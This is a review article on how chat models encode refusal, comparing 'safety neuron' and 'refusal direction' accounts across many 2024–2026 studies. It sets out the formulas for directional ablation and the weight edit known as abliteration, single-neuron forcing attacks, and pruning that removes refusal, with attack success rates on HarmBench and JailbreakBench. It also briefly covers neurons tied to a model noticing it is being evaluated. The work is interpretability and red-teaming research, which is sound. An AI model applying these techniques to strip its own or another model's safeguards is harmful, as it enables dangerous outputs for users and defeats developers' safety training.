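# Safety neurons and the refusal direction: two accounts of how language models refuse

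## How neurons add up to a refusal direction

In a chat model, refusal means declining a harmful request. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to answer ordinary requests and turn down dangerous ones. Many developers then release the model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that define it, run it privately and change it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that this lets users edit the refusal behaviour after release. How easily they can do so depends on how training has built refusal into the network.

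Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, traced safe behaviour to a small share of the model's neurons. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction in the model's internal activations. Simple algebra connects the two accounts, because the position of the network's state along a direction is a sum to which many parts of the network, including individual neurons, can contribute. It is still unclear how unevenly the contributions are spread and what an experimenter may conclude from changing one of them.

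### The residual stream and what adds to it

Chat models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based a style of analysis on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

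Attention heads and MLP neurons are the two kinds of unit that add to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in a layer's feed-forward part (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron). It computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed write vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. A neuron operates on one token's stream at a time and cannot compare tokens. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, conclude that neurons cannot find the harmful word in a prompt by themselves, so attention heads must first bring them the information.

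In current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that this is because each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, one of which can be strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore add its write vector on one prompt and subtract it on another.

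### Finding the direction and removing it

To estimate the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues run a model on harmful and on harmless prompts and record the residual stream just after the user's instruction, where the model is about to reply. They average the vectors for each group and subtract:

r = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means vector, r. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. r̂ is called the "refusal direction" because of its effects in experiments, where removing it suppresses refusal and adding r on harmless prompts induces refusal. Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents in the model, and say it may represent something like harm or danger.

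Removal is a projection. The number r̂ᵀx measures how far a stream vector x extends along r̂, and directional ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Since r̂ has length one, r̂ᵀx′ = r̂ᵀx − r̂ᵀx = 0. The part of x at right angles to r̂ does not change. The experimenter repeats the subtraction at every layer and every token so no later layer can restore the component along r̂.

Someone who holds the weights can make the change permanent. Let W be a matrix through which a layer writes to the stream, and t the layer's internal activations, so that the layer turns x into x + Wt. Replace W by

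W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

and the layer can no longer write anything along r̂. If every matrix that writes to the stream gets the same treatment, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, then x has no component along r̂ to begin with and nothing remains to subtract. The edited model and the ablated model compute the same outputs. This edit is what users call abliteration, which Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, describes as the standard recipe behind popular "uncensored" models.

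### A direction as a total

The columns of an MLP's output matrix are its neurons' write vectors. Writing aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢ for its write vector, the layer's output is the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, and its component along r̂ is

Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·r̂)

Each neuron's entry is the product of its activation aᵢ, which changes from prompt to prompt, and its alignment wᵢ·r̂, which is fixed once training ends. An attention head with output vector o adds the entry o·r̂. The entries from all earlier layers, plus the small contribution of the starting vector, sum to exactly r̂ᵀx.

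The vector r can be split into a sum in the same way, because averaging and subtracting preserve sums. A neuron's contribution to the length of r is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, multiplied by wᵢ·r̂. A neuron that writes strongly and equally along r̂ on every prompt therefore adds a lot to r̂ᵀx but nothing to r.

Abliteration sets wᵢ·r̂ to zero for every neuron in the model and makes the corresponding change to every attention head. A write vector is unlikely to be exactly orthogonal to r̂ already, so removing this single direction alters nearly every unit that writes to the residual stream, most of them by very little.

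The algebra also gives one way to choose safety neurons. Chu and colleagues project what each neuron writes onto a refusal direction, average the results over harmful prompts, and take the neurons with the largest positive averages. They select attention heads by the same test and call them refusal heads. They compute the direction from the model's replies, whereas Arditi and colleagues compute it from the prompts. By construction, the safety neurons Chu and colleagues choose are the largest entries in a direction. Chen and colleagues instead choose neurons by how much their activations differ between a model with safety training and one without it. This rule doesn't use a direction, so the overlap between their neurons and the large entries has to be measured by experiment.

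Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributes to the refusal direction r in four open-weight models. Attention layers made the largest single contributions in all four. The MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and in one model two MLP layers contributed in the opposite direction. A selected set of 28 to 48 percent of the contributing layers accounted for only 50 to 63 percent of r, yet removing the direction from the output of those layers alone achieved 88 to 101 percent of the full effect on refusal. Refusal may require the total to pass some threshold, in which case removing about half of it would usually be enough. The study measured only whole layers, so it leaves open how concentrated the signal is among the thousands of neurons in each MLP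 layer.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) analyzes attention heads but leaves out MLPs, on the grounds that their nonlinear activations make precise attribution difficult. The nonlinearity makes it hard to explain why a neuron has a particular activation, but once the activations are known, the layer's output can be divided exactly among its neurons.

### Eight neurons and a threshold

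A toy network shows how both accounts can pass their own tests. Suppose eight MLP neurons each add 1 along r̂ on a harmful prompt, nothing else contributes, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5. The total is 8, so the model refuses.

Setting one neuron to zero leaves a total of 7, and the model still refuses. Stopping the refusal this way requires zeroing three of the eight neurons. Ablating the direction removes all eight contributions at once and leaves 0. Changing a single neuron's contribution from +1 to −4 also stops the refusal, because the other seven add 7 and the total falls to 3. This works with any of the eight, even though each supplies only an eighth of the original signal.

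Zeroing and forcing differ only in degree. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such interventions on a single scale, where +1 is a unit's ordinary activation on a prompt, −1 is its activation on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between them. If the toy neuron is silent on harmless prompts, zeroing its activation puts it at −1 on this scale. Forcing its activation to −4 puts it at −9, far outside the range that either kind of prompt produces.

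In a second network the total is again 8, but one neuron contributes 6 and seven others together contribute the remaining 2. Zeroing the large neuron leaves 2 and stops refusal, while zeroing the other seven leaves 6 and the model still refuses, so refusal in this network can fairly be attributed to one neuron.

Directional ablation reduces the total to 0 in both networks, so it can't distinguish them. Forcing can't either, because even in the second network, pushing one of the seven small neurons to −4 lowers the total to about 3.7 and stops refusal. To distinguish the networks, an experimenter has to remove a neuron's normal contribution without adding one of the opposite sign, then compare the results across neurons.

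So a part can be sufficient to switch refusal off without being where refusal is stored. This distinction matters in practice because Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, stopped refusal in real models by pushing one neuron against its usual sign. A sufficient part also need not be the only one or the smallest. Siu and colleagues, for example, claim that their sets of layers are sufficient, but not that they are minimal.

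Two studies of behaviours other than refusal undermine the same inference, which gives reason to take the warning seriously. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from 16 attention heads that an earlier method had identified as the location of truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. The best possible edit to those heads worked about as well as retraining the model to be truthful. The best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often did just as well, and when the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing any one of five was enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where a standard tracing method located a stored fact with where editing it succeeded. Beyond the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation in success.

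### What the sum leaves out

The sum is exact for one run of the model, but it does not predict what happens when an experimenter removes one of its terms and runs the model again.

One reason is normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, so the layer reads the component along r̂ relative to the vector's total length. Suppose the toy stream has 8 along r̂ and 6 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, and the relative component is 0.80. Zeroing one neuron reduces the component along r̂ to 7, the length to about 9.2 and the relative component to 0.76. The relative component falls by about 5 percent, while the raw component falls by 12.5 percent. This difference shrinks as the stream holds more besides the refusal signal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* argues that the rescaling should matter little for ranking heads against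 each other, because it affects them all in much the same way.

Later layers also respond to the output of earlier ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads, though the compensation was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues, who studied neurons on a task of judging statements true or false, attribute at most 4.5 percent to normalisation. Their explanation is that some later neurons always oppose the signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. If the first toy network had a later neuron that subtracted a quarter of the total, the normal total would be 8 − 2 = 6, and zeroing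 one of the original eight units would leave 7 − 1.75 = 5.25. The loss would be 0.75 instead of 1, even though no unit had changed its rule. None of these studies measured refusal, so they do not establish whether it has such opposing neurons or how strong they are.

Finally, the sum counts only neurons that write along r̂. A neuron's reading weights are separate from its write vector, and Gerstner and Schütze describe a class of neurons that write at right angles to everything they read. Such a neuron could respond strongly to r̂ and turn it into the opening words of a refusal, yet add nothing to the sum. Some components must read r̂, or adding r to the stream would have no effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of an added refusal vector through the later layers of three models. The effect passed mainly through MLPs and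 the content that attention heads copy, and hardly at all through the heads' choice of which tokens to copy from. About a tenth of the connections between components recovered 85 percent of the effect. Silencing a neuron on that path could stop refusal as effectively as silencing one that writes along r̂. The projection rule of Chu and colleagues would miss such a neuron if it wrote nothing along r̂, but the activation comparison of Chen and colleagues could detect it.

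## What experiments on directions and on neurons each found

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They tested these candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. As the model's refusal direction, they chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and induced refusal when they added it, while changing little else. A vector from an arbitrary layer might therefore do worse.

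The experiments on directions tested removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful instructions and adding it on 100 harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered refusal and led the models to write text that a separate classifier judged unsafe. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

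They then edited the weights to make the removal permanent and tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of requests that the HarmBench judge classified as answered. A system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before a conversation.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
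|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The system prompt made little difference to Qwen but blocked most of the attack on Llama-2. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording does not fully explain the gap. Without the system prompt, the edited Llama-2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent of requests, so they were still able to answer. Something other than the removed direction must have kept them from complying when the prompt was present.

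The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The test's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

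### Other directions that also work

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They trained a vector so that removing it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the trained vector suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means, and the drop in TruthfulQA score was about 40 percent smaller on average. Some of the side effects of abliteration therefore come from how people estimate the direction.

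They also found refusal cones, which are regions where every direction controls refusal. A cone contains all the mixtures, with non-negative weights, of a few vectors at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Cones with more dimensions controlled refusal less reliably, especially in small models, where more of the sampled directions had little effect.

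Two orthogonal directions can still belong to one mechanism. Removing the first does not change the component along the second at that layer, but later layers take the altered stream as input and may then write less along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect between the difference-in-means direction and a trained vector orthogonal to it. They therefore set a stricter condition than orthogonality, under which removing one direction must not change how strongly the stream expresses the other at any layer.

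Several directions approximately met this condition and still suppressed refusal, though each new one did so more weakly. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once worked better, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is the best evidence against a single mechanism, but the researchers tested joint removal on only one small model. They also trained every vector towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference in means, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

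### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues' caveat that their direction might represent harm instead of refusal led to a different kind of test. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the stream at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. They looked at the model's mistakes, where its response didn't match whether the prompt was harmful. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model wrongly accepted lay closer to other harmful prompts, but at the end of the whole prompt they lay closer to other accepted prompts.

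The difference in means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama-2 its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding either vector makes models refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by refusal rates. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, adding the refusal direction pushed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This is easier to explain if the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely than if it represents harm.

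Evidence from other languages supports the same conclusion. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful prompts into 18 languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with about 8 percent of the prompts in languages with the most training data and over 70 percent in languages with much less. In languages between these extremes, such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still identify harmful prompts from the residual stream even where the model often complied. This harm signal did not produce enough activity along the refusal direction.

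The exact meaning of a harmfulness direction is less certain. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, in 71 of 75 training runs, the token ending the instruction explained how far prompts extended along the direction. A direction taken from that position can therefore partly reflect how prompts end. Clusters at the end of the instruction are open to the same objection, but it is hard to see why a record of the final token would change the model's answer about harm.

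### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to orthogonal.

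Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal rates: refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The reported results somewhat overstate the similarity between directions, because at the strengths Joad and colleagues chose, most directions made the models refuse over 90 percent of both kinds of prompt, leaving little room for differences. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it is not a person, and directions from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

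Removing directions gave less uniform results. Most single-category directions reversed few refusals on a pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, and in Gemma 2 9B none reversed more than 14.1 percent. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 69.5 to 87.1 percent, depending on the model. The direction for general safety refusals reversed only 1.8 to 14.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing it suppresses safety refusals.

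Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the overlap. These auxiliary networks rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, they found that a small set of features recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Adding just ten refusal features together was enough to increase refusal.

A shared core would also explain why the mixed direction worked so much better. Suppose each of the 11 directions has length one and is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part of equal length, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the middle of the measured range. Removing one category's direction leaves 71 percent of the length of the shared part. Removing the average of all 11 leaves only 29 percent, because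 averaging shrinks the category-specific parts. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from four datasets, so their direction was an average over many kinds of request.

Much of the original claim survives these challenges. In many models, one well-chosen direction is enough to suppress most refusals or to cause them. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a direction taken from one language covered by safety training also works in others. But other directions can have the same effect, and different reasons for refusing produce different activity in the residual stream. This suggests that the mechanism is not a single direction, even though changing one is often enough to control refusal.

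### Copying neurons from a safer model

The experiments on neurons first compared models instead of prompts. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained each further to prefer harmless replies. They ran the versions from before and after this safety training on the same text and ranked every MLP neuron by how much its activation differed. Then, as the earlier version wrote replies, they replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons at each token with those from the safety-trained version.

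Replacing about 20,000 neurons restored over 90 percent of the safety score. Those neurons made up 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect, and the effect quickly disappeared when the sets came from further down the ranking.

The 90 percent figure appears to compare final scores, so it includes safety the earlier model already had. On the main test set, the replacement closed 102 percent of the gap between the two models in Llama-2, 97 percent in Mistral and 81 percent in Gemma. When Chen and colleagues tried the same neurons in the base models, which had no instruction training, the replacement closed 63 to 67 percent of the gap. The neurons have a large effect, but a smaller one without the rest of the training.

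The score comes from a model trained to rate how harmful a reply is, so a harmless but useless answer can score as well as an explicit refusal. The training method could only rescale MLP activations, so replacing enough MLP neurons was bound to restore the effect. The experiment shows that a small share of these neurons is enough, but it can't show whether ordinary safety training, which often changes all the weights, would work through neurons or attention heads.

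About 15,000 of these neurons also ranked highly when Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful. Giving those neurons the helpful model's activations made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. The same neurons can therefore support either safety or helpfulness, depending on how strongly they activate.

The information in neurons was a poor guide to their effect on safety. A classifier using 1,500 top-ranked neurons predicted harmful replies with 79.4 percent accuracy, but one using 1,500 random neurons reached 78.8 percent. Much of the network contains information about harm, including parts that do not improve safety when an experimenter copies their activations.

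### Deleting weights and silencing heads

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead deleted parts of models that already had safety training, Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B. They call each entry in a weight matrix a neuron. In the 7B model, the write vector of one MLP neuron contains 4,096 such entries, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

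They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and how much for ordinary tasks, then deleted weights that ranked high only for refusal. Deleting less than 3 percent of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before. When they deleted the top-ranked safety weights without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, accuracy in the 7B model fell to about 35 percent. The accuracy scores are needed to interpret the attack success rate, because they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and a broken model can produce many such replies.

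Wei and colleagues' second experiment is closer to directional ablation. They split each weight matrix into ranks, each of which writes along one direction. Removing a rank changes the matrix as abliteration does, with that direction in place of r̂. But they chose the directions separately for each matrix, including matrices that do not write to the residual stream, and kept the edit orthogonal to directions important for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5 percent, was enough to break refusal while largely preserving accuracy. Safety can therefore depend on a small part of each matrix, but the experiment does not show that all the matrices share one direction.

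*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) found that individual attention heads can have a large effect on safety and that they mainly extract features. Models fine-tuned from the same base model also had overlapping safety heads.

Other work links attention heads to the refusal direction. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used the direction to choose which heads to silence and found safety concentrated in a small subset of heads. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues studied the eight heads that write most strongly along the direction. Given a string of text that defeats refusal, these heads shifted their attention away from the harmful instruction and wrote much less along the direction. The analysis covers only one model and one such string.

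As with Chen and colleagues' random neurons, a head whose activity reveals whether an instruction is harmful is not necessarily important for refusal. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the heads in Llama-2 7B could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. But they broke refusal less effectively by deleting the most accurate heads than by deleting the weights they had selected.

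### Do the rankings find parts that matter?

All these searches depend on a rule for ranking parts of the network, and a rule can produce consistent rankings that are wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven rules by deleting rows of weight matrices, which they also call neurons. If a rule is good, deleting its lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and deleting its highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

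Eswar and colleagues found that ranking rows by average activation was consistent but a poor guide to which rows the model needed. In Llama-3.1 8B, the ranking was almost the same from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But when they deleted the 30 percent of rows ranked lowest, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, reached about 140,000. It was 66 when they ranked rows by combining two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part contributes to a particular output. They did not test Chen and colleagues' rule, which compares activations between two models. But their result means that the overlap of more than 95 percent that Chen and colleagues found between safety neurons from different training runs is little evidence that those neurons are causally important, and that the evidence for this comes from replacing the neurons.

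Eswar and colleagues also used the rankings to strengthen refusal, by deleting rows that favour compliance. In Llama-3.1 8B, deleting rows chosen by attribution methods raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of matched harmless prompts. In a repeat run on hate prompts, one attribution method reached 81 percent refusal, compared with an average of 27 percent for deleting random rows in the same layers. Deleting rows ranked by average activation lowered refusal of hate prompts from 49 to 12 percent, so the effect depends on the choice of rows.

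Eswar and colleagues strengthened refusal using two attribution methods whose top-ranked sets of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, so neither set contains the only rows that can have this effect. Unwanted refusals also increased, from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent on a harder set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The experiment created new refusals by removing support for compliance, so it does not show which rows produced the model's existing refusals. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the rows they found are necessary.

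### What each design leaves unmeasured

As with the two toy networks, directional ablation does not show which units supplied the component it removes. In their experiments on neurons, Chen and colleagues measured how safe the replies became, but not how the replacement changed r̂ᵀx, the component along the refusal direction.

This gap is serious because the intervention was so large. The residual stream of Llama-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the write vectors of 20,000 neurons can add up to a change in practically any direction. The replacement may have increased the component along r̂, strengthened the signal for harm, or made replies safer by some other route. Repeating the replacement while holding r̂ᵀx at its original value would help separate these possibilities. If the safety gain disappeared, the neurons would have been working through the refusal direction, whereas if it remained,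 they would have another way to make the model safe.

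## Experiments that compare neurons and directions in the same models

### One neuron against the whole direction

Kazemi and colleagues tested both accounts in seven chat models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. In each model they forced a single MLP neuron to a new value, and in a separate run they removed the refusal direction at every layer. They then gave both versions the same 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set.

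Two models scored the replies. A Claude model counted the attack as successful if the reply was coherent and not a refusal. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted it as successful if the reply was unsafe. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

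| Intervention | Success, Claude | Success, Llama Guard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.7 | 91.9 | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, scaled value | 90.4 | 90.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Whole direction removed | 93.1 | 91.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Forcing one neuron stopped refusal about as often as removing the direction. Holding it at a fixed value also did the most damage, lowering the largest Llama model's MMLU score by 18.2 points. For the scaled version, Kazemi and colleagues measured how strongly the neuron responded to each prompt and intervened more strongly where the response was stronger. The neuron barely responds to ordinary questions, so this version hardly changes the model during MMLU. The small drop in its MMLU score is therefore weak evidence of how capable the model remains while the neuron is fully forced.

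Kazemi and colleagues conclude that individual neurons mediate safety and that training has not spread it robustly across the weights. This is hard to infer from their experiments because they changed the activations so much. On harmful prompts, the seven neurons had average activations with magnitudes between 0.23 and 10.3, and the researchers forced them to values of the opposite sign that were about 3 to 35 times as large. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where zeroing one of these neurons is about −1, the forced values lie between about −7 and −70. Kazemi and colleagues also tried zero, but it was not the best choice in any model.

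Changing a neuron's activation from a to a forced value m changes its layer's output by (m − a)w, where w is the neuron's write vector. Because m is much larger than a, this is close to adding the same large vector, mw, to every token's residual stream at that layer. Forcing a neuron's value could therefore stop refusal even if the neuron normally contributes little to refusal, as long as w points partly in a direction that suppresses it.

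The write vectors point partly along r̂. At the layer where Kazemi and colleagues took the refusal direction, the best-aligned neuron had a cosine with it of 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model. That is 1.5 to 3 times the largest value expected from random vectors. In two of the seven models, this was also the neuron their attack had selected. One of the two is Llama 3.1 70B, where the cosine was 0.17, so the push moves the stream almost six times as far at right angles to r̂ as along it. The movement at right angles could explain the drop in MMLU score, but Qwen3 1.7B, with a similar cosine, lost only 0.6 points.

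However, a large push alone is not enough. When the researchers forced single coordinates of the residual stream instead of neurons, the best one reached only 45 percent attack success in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 percent in Qwen3 8B. Forcing randomly chosen neurons equally hard would be a closer comparison.

The selected neurons also carry information about harm when nobody changes their activations. Kazemi and colleagues used each neuron's activation to sort 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but dangerous-sounding. The chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 0.97 for the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as for Llama Guard, and 0.85 to 0.91 in the other models. Guessing would give 0.5. So these neurons take part in processing harmful requests, though a component can detect harm accurately without being important for refusal, as Wei and colleagues found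 with attention heads.

In Qwen3 14B, changing any one of three neurons in different layers was enough to stop refusal. The neurons might form a chain in which each one is necessary, or they might be three of many that contribute to a total, which a large enough change to any one can cancel. Zeroing each neuron separately would help distinguish these cases, because it would break a chain but might barely change a total with many contributors.

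### Silencing a thousandth of the neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, ranked MLP neurons by how much their average activation differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then set the top 0.1 percent to zero all at once. Silencing neurons gives better evidence of where refusal comes from than forcing them to activate.

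The effect varied widely across eight chat models. Refusal of the JailbreakBench requests fell from 87 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90 to 58 percent in Qwen2.5 3B. Herring and colleagues say that refusal fell by more than half consistently across model sizes, but in two of the eight models it did not. They also do not report a comparison with silencing randomly chosen neurons.

Herring and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, which can miss refusals worded differently. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an unmodified Qwen3 14B was asked to argue that immigrants hardly pay taxes. It wrote an article calling the idea a myth, without using a stock refusal phrase. Herring and colleagues also had a language model score how harmful the replies were, using a rubric. Those scores rose on average by 6 percent in the Llama models and 31 percent in the Qwen models, while the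 keyword refusal rate fell on average by 54 and 67 percentage points. Many of the replies that no longer counted as refusals must therefore have contained little harmful help, especially those from Llama.

The baselines are another reason for caution. Herring and colleagues report that unmodified Llama 3.2 1B refused 90 percent of the requests in one table and 43 percent in another. They attribute such gaps to the smaller set of prompts they used to find neurons for the second table, but that choice cannot affect a model whose neurons they have not changed.

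Silencing the neurons kept MMLU accuracy within one point of its original level, whereas subtracting a steering vector at full strength reduced it to nearly zero. Directional ablation, which removes only the activation's existing component along the refusal direction, lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points in Kazemi and colleagues' models. The steering result therefore does not show that targeting neurons preserves accuracy better than targeting the refusal direction.

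Herring and colleagues also state that the refusal direction "decomposes" into these neurons, but they did not measure this. Their method never computes r̂, so it cannot show how much of r̂ᵀx comes from the neurons. In the two models whose layers they examined closely, 90 and 95 percent of the 200 top-ranked neurons were in the last quarter of the network. Researchers usually take the refusal direction from nearer the middle, and a neuron cannot affect the residual stream at earlier layers. The late neurons might still write along r̂ in later layers, or respond to what earlier layers wrote along it.

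In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured such a link for a different set of neurons. They studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and looked for neurons that behave differently when it writes that someone is testing it. Holding up to 30,000 of these neurons at their average activation made the model refuse less. They then repeated the intervention while preserving each MLP layer's original output along the refusal direction. A similar experiment on Chen and colleagues' safety neurons would show how those neurons work.

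Preserving that component accounted for 48 to 57 percent of the fall in refusal, although only 111 of the 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned with the direction. Using one direction for all layers instead of a separate one for each gave estimates of 35 and 55 percent. The rest of the fall must have had other causes, possibly including changes along refusal directions that a difference in means does not capture. Since Feng and colleagues did not choose these neurons for their role in refusal, the share could be quite different for safety neurons.

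### Which layers write the direction

Siu and colleagues traced the refusal direction back to the layers that write it. Although attention made the largest single contributions to r, the layers they selected as sufficient included 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers across the four models.

The MLP layers matter because they generally write towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, whereas attention responds more to the content. Suppose attention adds 4 along r̂ on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, MLPs add 3 on both, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. The total is 7 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones, so the model refuses only the harmful prompts. The difference in means is 4 and comes entirely from attention, but removing the MLP contribution also stops refusal, because it lowers the harmful total to 4. A layer's share of the difference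 in means can therefore understate how much refusal depends on that layer.

When Siu and colleagues intervened only on the layers they had not selected, attack success was 2 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 3 percent in Phi-4 Mini, but 18 percent in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35 percent in Qwen3 4B. The selected layers therefore accounted for most of the effect, but in some models other layers contributed too. When the researchers repeated the search and broke near-ties at random, 8 to 12 layers were selected every time and the others varied.

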